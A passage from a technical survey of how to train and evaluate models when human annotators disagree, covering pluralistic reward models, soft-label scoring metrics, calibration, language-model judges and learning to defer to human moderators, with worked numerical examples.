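This doesn't affect which response to a prompt ranks highest, whether by mean or by quantile, because c multiplies all those scores equally. But it matters if a developer sets a minimum acceptable reward or balances the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, c could also differ between prompts, in which case a deviation of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show which prompt is more divisive.

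Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add labels showing whether a response's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ the lower. If a share q₁ of judgments puts the response above τ₁ and a share q₂ puts it above τ₂, we can convert the shares to z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂) and solve for

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

With thresholds of −1 and 0, if 84% of judgments put a response above −1 and 50% put it above 0, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is 0 and the deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, z₁ is 0.5, so the mean is still 0 but the deviation is 2. Half the judgments fall below 0 in both cases, but more fall below −1 in the second. Thresholds that are very close together give nearly the same information, and extreme ones give little because almost every response falls on the same side.

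The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is designated as better. The three versions with thresholds scored 78.4 to 82.1%. A Gaussian model without thresholds scored 73.2%, and ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored 71.7% with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels. Results were less clear on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, where the soft-label Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3% and two of the threshold versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%. After training on HelpSteer3, a larger dataset, all three threshold versions scored higher on PPE-P than the soft-label model, at 61.4 to 63.0% against 60.9%.

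These results are hard to interpret because the threshold labels came from machines. Existing preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues scored each response with another reward model or with one of two DeepSeek language models, then converted the score into a yes or no for each threshold. The formula for σ requires the share of people who place a response above a threshold, but a single machine label doesn't show how much people disagree. The learned deviation may partly reflect how hard the machine label is to predict. The method did recover the true means and deviations in a simulation, but there the researchers drew each threshold label from the response's true distribution.

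The accuracy gains may simply come from the threshold labels, which contain a capable judge's information about quality and which none of the baselines in the main comparison received. Giving an ordinary Bradley–Terry model the same machine scores would show how much the deviations contribute.

Human threshold labels would be a better test. A team could ask annotators whether each response is acceptable and whether it is excellent. The team would need many answers. With 20 people, it could barely tell a deviation of 1 from a deviation of 2, because the corresponding shares of 84% and 69% have standard errors of 8 and 10 points. The reward model would have to pool answers about similar responses.

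### Several rewards for one population

A set of complete reward functions can represent what independent draws can't, because each function scores both responses in a pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira, uses this idea. It calls an ensemble of reward functions pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the share of functions that score a response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example about lending money to a brother, one function with 60% of the weight could rank the responses as the majority does (A, B, C), and another with 40% could rank them as the minority does (B, C, A). Together they match all three splits, which no single Bradley–Terry reward can do.

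Such an ensemble needs only the vote shares, not the annotators' identities, but its members may not correspond to real groups. If half of a population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, the votes on every pair split evenly. The same happens if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. The compromise that nobody ranks last is B in the first population and A in the second, but vote shares can't show which population produced the data.

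With annotator identities, a team can sort people into groups and fit a reward r_g to each. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF (2024) learns such a mixture of rewards with expectation–maximisation, then trains one language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst:

maximise over π: min over g of E[r_g(y)], with y drawn from π.

This can leave everyone else much worse off. In the previous section's population, 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.1, and 40% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.3. The max–min solution answers A only 18% of the time, so both groups get an average value of 0.26. Compared with always answering A, the minority gains 0.16 per person and the majority loses 0.74.

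The method also compares the groups' reward levels, which pairwise choices don't determine. If we add 1 to all of the majority's rewards, every comparison within each group stays the same, but the minority is always the worse-off group and the solution is to answer B every time. If we add 1 to the minority's rewards instead, the solution is to answer A every time. Developers therefore need a common zero point, such as each group's average reward for the starting model's responses, and which zero point they choose affects who benefits.

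### Rewards for particular countries

Another option is to keep the groups' rewards separate and use the one that fits the user. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, built reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand, from ratings in the PRISM dataset. They started from a general reward model r₀ and used it to decide which of a country's comparisons to learn from. A filter removes most pairs on which the country's annotators agree with the general model. Each remaining pair gets the weight

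W = min(e^((r₀(chosen) − r₀(rejected))/β), 1).

With β = 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.14 if the general model scores the rejected response 2 points higher than the chosen one. The researchers reason that mild disagreement with the general model is likely to reflect a subtle cultural difference, while strong disagreement is more likely to reflect an error or an extreme view.

The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries for the smaller of two reward models.

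| Training on the country's comparisons | All the country's pairs | Pairs where its annotators contradict the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Weighting alone made the models worse at predicting the choices that set a country apart, and slightly worse overall. Combining it with the filter improved both figures, but tuning then raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points while losing most of the gain on contradicting pairs. With the larger reward model, weighting was less than 0.2 points better than ordinary training, and adding the filter made the result worse than ordinary training.

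Oh and colleagues say that higher accuracy on the contradicting pairs isn't always better, because it could mean that a model has absorbed extreme or mistaken views. That is reasonable, but the weights don't distinguish those views from sincere ones, because they measure only the distance from a general model trained mostly on other people's preferences. Oh and colleagues also warn that a national average can hide minorities within the country.

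### Learning from one person's choices

A reward model can also take a user's earlier choices as input. Oh and colleagues describe two such methods. PAL represents each person as a weighted mixture of a few learned prototypes, so it can estimate a new user's weights from a handful of comparisons. VPL uses a neural network to compress a person's choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as input along with the response. Researchers have tested both mostly on synthetic preferences or preferences between images.

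Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) a list of someone's past comparisons and have it predict the next one. The network needs neither a personal profile nor retraining for a new person. But they prove that a simple one-layer version can stay wrong about some new people even with unlimited examples of their choices.

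This is because a person's average choice levels off as their preference gets stronger. If each comparison is scored +1 when the person picks the first response and −1 otherwise, a reward gap of g between the responses gives an average score of tanh(g/2). That is 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.96 for a gap of 4, so a preference four times as strong only about doubles the average. The simple network multiplies these averages by fixed weights, so it can't correct for this curve for every possible person.

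Response times can help because people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Sun and colleagues use a standard model in which evidence builds up, at a speed set by the reward gap g, until it reaches a boundary. The average response time is tanh(g/2)/(2g), in the model's units, and dividing the average score by it gives exactly 2g.

In simulations, the one-layer network without response times was 94% accurate for people like those in its training data and 78% accurate for people with different tastes. With response times, it was 88% and 89% accurate, respectively. Another test used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. After 16 example choices, GPT-2, a small language model, predicted a new group's choices with 63% accuracy without response times and 71% with them.

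Under the Bradley–Terry model that Sun and colleagues assume, ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's reward, including how strong the preferences are, from enough varied choices. Their conclusion that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to new people therefore goes too far. Their proof shows a limit of the simple network rather than of the data. GPT-2, which has many layers, also did badly on new tastes in the simulations (69%), but training on a wider variety of people might fix that. Response times would be harder to use with chatbots, where the time someone takes may depend mostly on how long the responses are. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable times may be difficult to collect.

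### The same vote under each treatment

Suppose the reward model already scored A 2 points above B before the 3–2 vote for A in our earlier example. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 2-point lead means an 88% chance that A wins.

If RGPO infers that A is truly better, it trains on "A wins" with a weight of 0.51. The loss still pushes the two rewards further apart, with a force of 0.51 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.06, compared with 0.11 for a unanimous vote. A contested pair therefore moves the rewards in the same direction as a unanimous one, but more slowly.

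A model trained to match the vote share has a target of 60%. Its prediction of 88% is too high, so a soft-label Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two rewards closer together, with a gradient of 0.88 − 0.6 = 0.28. In a Gaussian model, the push stops when the gap between the means is 0.25 times √(σ_A² + σ_B²). Training can reach that point by bringing the means closer or by increasing the standard deviations, and this vote alone gives no reason to prefer either.

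If the voters belong to two known camps, the three votes for A train one reward and the two votes for B train another. Each reward learns to rank its own camp's choice higher without having to fit the other camp's votes, but it is trained on fewer labels.

### Who chooses the reward

These methods differ in what they need once the system is in use and in who decides which preferences count.

| Method | Needed in use | Who or what decides |
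|---|---|---|
| Reliability weights | Nothing about the user | The annotators whom the statistical model rates as reliable |
| Distribution of rewards | A rule that turns each distribution into a score | The developer, by choosing the mean or a quantile |
| Calibrated ensemble | A rule for combining the rewards or picking one | The developer |
| Max–min | Nothing about the user | The developer, by setting the groups and the zero point |
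| Country rewards | The user's country | The developer's grouping and that country's annotators |
| Rewards from past choices | Comparisons from the user, perhaps with response times | The user, within the developer's limits |

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for giving users the most say. A pooled reward is fitted to an average user who may not exist, and it is a poor fit for someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style. Gârbacea claims that personalisation would serve such users better without making anyone else worse off.

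The case for personalisation is most convincing for matters of style, where one person's answer rarely affects anybody else. It is weaker when a response can harm a third party or when users reward flattery. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles, psychological manipulation and locking in a person's current values, and proposes keeping some safety rules the same for everyone. Someone still has to write those rules, so personalisation reduces the number of collective decisions but doesn't eliminate them.

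A person's preferences also change with the situation. Someone who wants a one-line answer while fixing a fault at work may want a long explanation while studying. A reward that depends only on the person averages over these situations, much as a pooled reward averages over people.

### Silencing a minority or preserving noise

Reliability weighting can override a minority even on a pair where most of the votes come from its members. Suppose a fifth of annotators share a taste that differs from the majority's on 40% of pairs. If we ignore ties, Dawid and Skene's model will rate them about 60% accurate, and may rate the majority's annotators 95% accurate. Now suppose three annotators from the minority prefer B on some pair, and one from the majority prefers A. The votes for B add up to 3 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.2 in log-odds, and the vote for A counts for ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. Starting from even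 odds, the model gives A an 85% probability of being better.

RGPO's benchmark scores wouldn't reveal this, because they measure what one automatic judge prefers. A developer could check by listing the pairs where the inferred outcome contradicts the raw majority and seeing whether the same annotators are repeatedly overruled on the same kinds of request.

Methods that preserve disagreement can also preserve noise from careless annotators. Five people clicking at random will often produce a 3–2 vote, and a distributional model will learn it as a real division of opinion. If the model ranks responses by a low quantile, it will avoid answers that annotators merely found tedious to compare. Personal rewards are more vulnerable to noise because they rely on few choices. Someone with no preference between blunt and cautious answers has about an 11% chance of picking the same style at least eight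 times in ten comparisons. The system would then assign that user a preference they don't have, and if it stopped offering the other style, they would have little chance to correct it.

Repeated comparisons and tests on held-out choices help tell these cases apart. Suppose the developer splits the pairs into two halves. If annotators who dissent in one half dissent in the same direction on similar pairs in the other, they probably share a view or a reading of the instructions. If they don't, a separate reward for them would mostly fit noise. For group rewards, the developer can shuffle people among the groups and retrain, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with demographic groups. The real groups should get their own rewards only if models trained on them predict held-out choices better than models trained on the shuffled groups.

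## Scoring models when the reference labels disagree

Suppose 60% of the news site's readers would call "You people never learn" toxic. One filter gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.95. Both filters are right when scored against the majority label, but only the first filter's probability matches the share of readers who would call the comment toxic. The site has to choose a score that measures what it wants from the filter, and then check how much that score depends on who supplied the labels.

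### Accuracy and its ceiling

Accuracy against the majority label is the share of items on which the model's most probable answer matches the annotators' most common one. It counts a 51–49 vote the same as a unanimous one. A filter that misses ten explicit slurs therefore scores the same as one that matches a large minority on ten contested comments. Plank calls this practice "severely flawed" for many tasks. The metric still suits a site that enforces one policy, as long as the majority vote follows that policy.

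Per-annotator accuracy compares the model's answer with every individual label. A model that predicts the same label for all annotators does best by choosing each comment's most common label, so its highest possible score is the average share of annotators who chose that label. For the five comments in the label table, that is (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.75 + 0.5)/5 = 0.77. Only an annotator model can score higher, because it can predict "toxic" for Ana and "not toxic" for Dev on the same comment.

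A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with one another, so their agreement rate is not a ceiling on the model's score. If 60% of annotators label a comment "toxic" and 40% do not, two random annotators agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that answers "toxic" matches a random annotator 60% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui made the same general point with simulations in 2022.

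Estimates of the ceiling are also too high when each item has few labels. If annotators overall would split 60–40 on each comment but only five of them label it, the most common label gets 70% of the votes on average, because some groups of five split more unevenly than 60–40 by chance. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) corrects for bias in ceilings of this kind.

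An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without a ceiling or a human score for comparison. The site can get a human score by comparing each annotator's labels with the majority vote of the other annotators.

### Scoring the whole distribution

The alternatives compare the model's probability for each class, f(c), with the soft label s(c), the share of annotators who chose class c. The soft-label training loss, cross-entropy, also works as a score. It is −Σ_c s(c) ln f(c), and its lowest possible value is above zero when annotators disagree, such as 0.67 for a comment they split 60–40.

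The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a distance between two distributions. If m is the average of s and f, and H is the entropy in bits, it is

JSD = H(m) − ½H(s) − ½H(f),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Researchers often report 1 − JSD, so that higher is better.

Soft micro F1 measures overlap directly:

2 Σ min(s(c), f(c)) / Σ (s(c) + f(c)),

where both sums run over all items and classes. If each item has exactly one label per annotator, this is simply the average of Σ_c min(s(c), f(c)), the share of annotators' answers that the model accounts for. Kurniawan and colleagues brought the idea to language tasks from remote sensing, where one patch of a satellite image can be part land and part water. Harju and Mesaros (2023), in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall*, had used a similar score for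 sound recordings.

The table scores three filters on the 60–40 comment. They give "toxic" probabilities of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.45.

| Score | Predicts 0.60 | Predicts 0.95 | Predicts 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Per-annotator accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| 1 − JSD | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Soft micro F1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

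The 0.95 filter does better than the 0.45 filter on both kinds of accuracy and worse on the other three scores. If the site removes every comment whose probability is above 0.5, only the 0.95 filter matches the majority's decision. If the goal is to estimate how divided readers are, the 0.45 filter is much closer to the actual split.

Scores for distributions can also rank the same models differently. Suppose annotators agree unanimously on the label for each of ten comments. One filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 on nine comments and 0.001 on the tenth, and another gives it 0.6 on all ten. The first has the better soft micro F1 (0.90 against 0.60) but the worse cross-entropy (0.69 against 0.51), because cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability given to an observed label approaches zero.

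Soft micro F1 can reward overconfident predictions when items have few labels. Suppose 60% of readers would call each comment in a test set toxic, but each comment has only one label. A filter that predicts 0.6 for every comment scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a filter that predicts 1 scores 0.6. With three labels per comment, the best-scoring prediction is 0.67, which is still too high. Cross-entropy is safer for test sets with few labels per item because its best-scoring prediction is 0.6 however many labels each comment has.

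The Jensen–Shannon score is harder to interpret because it tends to stay close to 1. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that it is never lower than soft accuracy, their name for soft micro F1 when each annotator picks one class. In their example, a model that predicts 20–80 when annotators split 50–50 has a soft accuracy of 0.7 but a Jensen–Shannon score above 0.9.

They also tested which scores match expert judgment, using the legal-help requests from their comparison of 14 training methods. Eighteen lawyers made about 1,200 comparisons, each time judging which of two methods had better identified the areas of law in a request. The researchers used these judgments to rank the methods, then correlated the ranking with each score.

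| Score | Correlation, RoBERTa | Correlation, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 on majority labels | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 1 − JSD | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

For RoBERTa, the smaller language model, soft labels made little difference to how well F1 matched the lawyers' ranking. For Llama, the scores based on soft labels matched the ranking better, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. The results come from one dataset and only 12 or 13 methods per model, so they don't establish which score is best. They are evidence against entropy correlation, which measures whether a model is most uncertain about the items that divide annotators most. This measure ignores which answer the annotators preferred, so a model that predicts 40–60 for every 60–40 comment can get a perfect score.

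### Calibrated to the vote, wrong about the annotators

A site that sends uncertain comments to a moderator relies on the filter's confidence, so it will want to check the filter's calibration. As the comparison of training methods showed, calibration depends on which labels count as correct. For example, a filter may be 95% confident that comments like "You people never learn" are toxic. If the majority vote on such comments is nearly always "toxic", but a randomly chosen annotator agrees only 60% of the time, the filter looks well calibrated against majority labels and overconfident against individual annotators' labels.

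Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that the usual correction, temperature scaling, can make this worse. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Developers choose the T that best fits held-out labels, normally majority labels.

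The researchers first tried this on made-up data with three clusters of points. Annotators agreed about two of the clusters and split 70–30 on the middle one, so its majority label was always the same. Fitting T to the majority labels gave 0.62, which raised the model's confidence. Calibration error against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, so a developer who checked only that measure would think the correction had worked. But error against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

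They then compared fitting T to majority labels, to soft labels, and to one randomly drawn label per item. The table gives calibration error against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution.

| Dataset and model | Annotators | Majority labels | Soft labels | One random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10H), ResNet-50 | Real, about 51 per image | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
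| Sentence pairs (ChaosNLI), RoBERTa-Large | Real, 100 per pair | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019), EfficientNet-B4 | Synthetic, 9 per image | 18.72% | 9.76% | 10.09% |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST), ResNet-18 | Synthetic, 5 per image | 22.25% | 5.13% | 5.07% |

Temperature scaling works as well with one random label per item as with the full label distribution, because it fits a single number to thousands of items and the randomness averages out. A site can therefore calibrate its filter with only one label per item, as long as it uses individual labels rather than majority votes. More flexible corrections didn't help when they were fitted to majority labels.

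The largest errors in the table come from the two skin datasets, whose annotators are simulated. For ISIC 2019, the researchers drew nine labels per image from a confusion matrix designed to match the rate at which dermatologists agree. The labels depend only on the image's consensus diagnosis, so an obvious melanoma gets as much disagreement as a borderline one. These results show that the methods can recover the kind of disagreement the researchers built in, but the improvement may be larger or smaller with real doctors.

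Tao and colleagues call a label drawn from the annotators' distribution the "true label". That definition fits questions of opinion. A clinic that wants to know the chance of cancer should instead calibrate its model against biopsy results, and a site that enforces a written rule should use its moderator's rulings.

Low calibration error also doesn't mean that a model gets individual items right. Suppose half the comments are unanimously toxic and 60% of annotators call each of the others toxic. A filter that gives every comment 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the two kinds apart. On the photographs, one correction had the lowest calibration error for ResNet-50 (0.72%), but its Brier score (the squared distance from the soft label) was slightly worse than that of temperature scaling on majority labels (0.115 against 0.112). So the site should report a score for the whole distribution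 along with calibration error.

### The same models, different annotators

A model's score can change when the reference labels change. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* scored the same models against the original test labels and against new human ones, and attributed part of the models' measured errors on ambiguous items to mistakes in the original labels.

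*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested how much the kind of annotator hired matters. MultiPref, which covers six language models, suits this test because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons, although MultiPref's makers assumed that annotators within a group don't vary. The "expert majority" therefore depends on a tie-breaking rule for about half the data.

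To avoid choosing a rule, Jha used only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these comparisons, counting a tie as a label, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On a second dataset, MT-Bench, Jha compared the benchmark's authors with recruited experts on 246 similar cases. Their labels differed on 30.5% of these cases, and they chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

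Jha calls 9.2% a minimum because annotators who agree among themselves are probably judging easier cases. Whether it is a minimum depends on the rule for scoring the remaining comparisons. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5%, if every split within a pool counts as a tie, to 29.8%, if the rule always picks a winner when either annotator named one.

These figures alone don't show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards, since two pairs from the same pool would sometimes disagree too. Jha could check this using the comparisons where the four annotators split two against two. If the pools were interchangeable, the two experts would agree with each other in a third of those cases. A much higher share would point to a difference between the pools.

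Despite these disagreements, both pools ranked the six models in the same order on MultiPref and on MT-Bench. Reversals can cancel out in an average. If 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons reverse, but 46 change from wins to losses and 46 from losses to wins, its win rate stays the same. The 92 changed labels still matter to anyone who uses labels individually, such as a team scoring one decision at a time or checking whether a judge agrees with people on each comparison.

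Jha expects reward models to be vulnerable too, but tested only judges. A reward model also pools many comparisons, so some random reversals should cancel out, but this would not remove reversals that follow a pattern, such as experts consistently preferring shorter answers.

### How stable is the ranking?

The unchanged ranking is weak evidence that the choice of annotators doesn't matter, because it covers only six models and one of the gaps between them was very large. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one's shift exceeds the higher one's by more than the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of the difference between two models' shifts at 2.6 points, so the closest pair, which was 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance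 of swapping.

To estimate what would happen on larger leaderboards, Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the same range of win rates.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

The calculation assumes that the shifts are roughly normal, independent between models and as large on other leaderboards as on this one. These assumptions are hard to check with only six models. Jha supports the estimate by resampling the MultiPref comparisons, which also changed the ranking 28% of the time.

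That match is less reassuring than it seems. The formula gives 0.28 for six evenly spaced models, but the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Using those gaps in the same formula, and treating each pair as independent, gives a chance of about 0.6 of at least one swap. Resampling also measures something different, since it keeps the same two pools and varies only which comparisons they judged. The general conclusion still holds, because swaps become more likely as models get closer together. But 0.28 and 0.86 are rough estimates, and a swap between two nearly equal models may not matter to someone choosing between them.

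### Can a language model replace an annotator?

Many teams now use a language model as the annotator or judge, as the benchmarks in the previous section did. To justify this, they usually report how often the judge matches the human majority. That doesn't show whether the judge is as good as another person, because people don't always match the majority either.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

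1. Leave out one annotator, say Carla. For each item, calculate how many of the remaining annotators agree with Carla and how many agree with the model.
2. Count the items on which the model does at least as well as Carla, and those on which Carla does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share is higher than Carla's share minus a margin. The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is. The researchers suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
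4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On comment 3 of the label table, Carla said "not toxic", while three of the other four annotators said "toxic" and one said "not toxic". A model that outputs "toxic" matches three of those four and Carla matches one, so the model wins that comment. Suppose that over 100 comments the model wins 20, Carla wins 15 and they tie on 65. The model then wins or ties on a share of 0.85, and Carla on 0.80. With a margin of 0.1, the t-statistic is about 2.5 in the model's favour, which is significant before the correction. With no margin it is about 0.8, which is not significant. Because the margin can change the outcome, a team should choose it before seeing the results.

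The researchers tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On eight of them, at least one model passed with a plain prompt. Adding four examples to the prompt let some models pass on a ninth, a set of summary ratings. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features related to colour but struggled with shape.

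The test favours models that give the majority's answer. Calderon and colleagues prove that when annotators choose between categories, the best possible judge always gives that answer. Leaving out a minority annotator removes one vote from the minority and none from the majority, so the judge always does at least as well as that annotator. A judge can therefore get a perfect score without ever giving the answer that 40% of people prefer. When one label dominates, a judge can pass by always giving that label. The researchers suggest giving more weight to rare labels or to particular annotators when minority views matter.

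### When annotators label different items

The test also requires the same annotators to label all the items, which crowdsourced datasets rarely provide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its test repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the test rules out, at the 5% level, a rise of more than a tenth in disagreement (1 − alpha). On MultiPref, where alpha was 0.28, the allowed rise is 0.1 × 0.72 ≈ 0.07, so alpha could fall to about 0.21.

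The researchers tested 18 recent models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Every model tested passed at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging persuasiveness. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has separately known answers, so the researchers could check whether the test picks out accurate models. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

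Passing the test means little when the human annotators barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha dropped below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of the datasets on preferences between generated images, videos or speech clips fall below 0.2.

A model can also pass while ignoring a minority. When the researchers simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed if the larger group dominated. They suggest testing each group separately if the groups are known. If the groups are unknown, a stricter version of the test can be used, which also fails a model that raises agreement too much, since too much agreement hides the variation between people.

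### Judges that lean towards the crowd

How often a judge agrees with human labels can also depend on which group of annotators supplied them. Jha had three open-weight language models judge samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing each pair of responses in both orders. On comparisons where a model gave the same verdict in both orders, all three models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority.

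| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

The differences are statistically significant, but they shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when all comparisons count, and two of the three confidence intervals then reach zero. The cause is unclear. The lean was smaller in the steadier judges, which contradicts Jha's first explanation that noisy labels were hiding a larger effect. The lean may instead come from the judges' own training data, if most of it came from crowdworkers, but Jha couldn't test this.

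Other choices affected the judges' answers much more than the pool did. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the preferred response on 24 to 45% of comparisons, depending on the judge. When only the output format changed, from a structured object to a single digit, one judge gave the same answer as before on just 47% of 500 comparisons. A team that reports only that its judge agrees with people 54% of the time omits choices that can strongly affect that figure, such as response order and output format.

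### What to report with a score

A reader needs the following information to interpret a score on data with disagreement:

- Who the annotators were, what question they answered, how many labelled each item and how the team settled ties.
- What the reference label represents, such as a written rule, the most common opinion or the full range of opinions.
- How well the annotators agreed, along with the estimated ceiling or the score of a typical annotator on the same items.
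- A score against the majority label or ruling, and a score for the whole distribution if the model's probabilities matter. With few labels per item, the second should be cross-entropy or a Brier score.
- Which labels the team used to measure calibration, and whether any of the annotators were simulated.
- Results for each group of annotators, and for a different tie-breaking rule or annotator pool if the data allow it.
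- The gaps between neighbouring models in a ranking, compared with how far their scores move when the annotators change.
- For a language-model judge, the exact model, prompt and output format, results in both response orders, and the margin used in any replacement test.
- The individual labels, with anonymous annotator codes, so that others can calculate a different score.

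## Dividing decisions between a model and several people

For each new comment, the news site can use its filter's answer or ask one of its moderators. Calibrated probabilities show how far to trust the filter, but the choice also depends on how well each moderator would judge that comment. Learning to defer trains a system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and that of an expert, meaning any person who can take the case.

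### The best rule

Suppose for now that every comment has one correct label, such as the one the site's written policy implies. For comments like x, let η_k(x) be the probability that label k is correct, and α_j(x) the probability that expert j answers correctly. If the system answers k itself, it is wrong with probability 1 − η_k(x). If it hands the comment to expert j, the probability of error is 1 − α_j(x). The system makes the fewest errors by always taking the option that is most likely to be right. The model should therefore decide whenever

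max_k η_k(x) ≥ max_j α_j(x),

and otherwise the expert with the highest α_j(x) should.

Suppose the filter's most probable label has a 0.7 chance of being right, and two moderators have chances of 0.6 and 0.85. The second moderator decides, and the risk of error falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If the site counts the time a moderator spends on a comment as equal to 0.2 errors, it subtracts 0.2 from each moderator's chance. The second moderator's score is then 0.65, which is below the filter's 0.7, so the filter decides.

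A common shortcut is to send people the cases the model is least sure about. People may find the same cases hard, an objection that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel raised when they introduced learning to defer in 2018 and that Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) repeat in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*. Suppose a moderator has time for only one of two comments. On the first, the filter and the moderator each have a 0.55 chance of being right. On the second, the filter's chance is 0.8 and the moderator's is 0.95. The shortcut sends the moderator the first comment and gains nothing, while sending the second would raise the expected number of correct decisions by 0.15. However, the shortcut needs no data on the moderators, and Leitão and colleagues accept that it already brings substantial gains.

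### Why training needs a surrogate loss

The system has to learn these probabilities from past comments, using the correct labels and the experts' answers. Developers train it by minimising a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the number of wrong decisions. Gradient-based training can't minimise that number directly, because its gradient is usually zero: a slight change to a network's scores rarely changes any decision.

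A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it also lowers the error rate to that of the best rule. Some plausible losses are not consistent. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) prove that an earlier method for training a model and several experts as a team is inconsistent.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, introduced the first consistent surrogate for more than two classes and a single expert. Later work, including Mao, Mohri and Zhong's *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), extended the approach to several experts. The network gives one score to each class and one to each expert, and a softmax turns all the scores into shares that add up to 1. If q_k is the share of class k and d_j the share of expert j, the loss on a comment with correct label y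 is

L = −ln q_y − Σ_j ln d_j,

where the sum covers only the experts who answered correctly. This is called the additive loss, because it adds a term for each correct expert.

Averaged over many comments like x, the loss is −Σ_k η_k ln q_k − Σ_j α_j ln d_j. Its minimum makes each share proportional to its weight, and the weights add up to 1 + Σ_j α_j, so the ideal shares are

q_k = η_k/(1 + Σ_j α_j) and d_j = α_j/(1 + Σ_j α_j).

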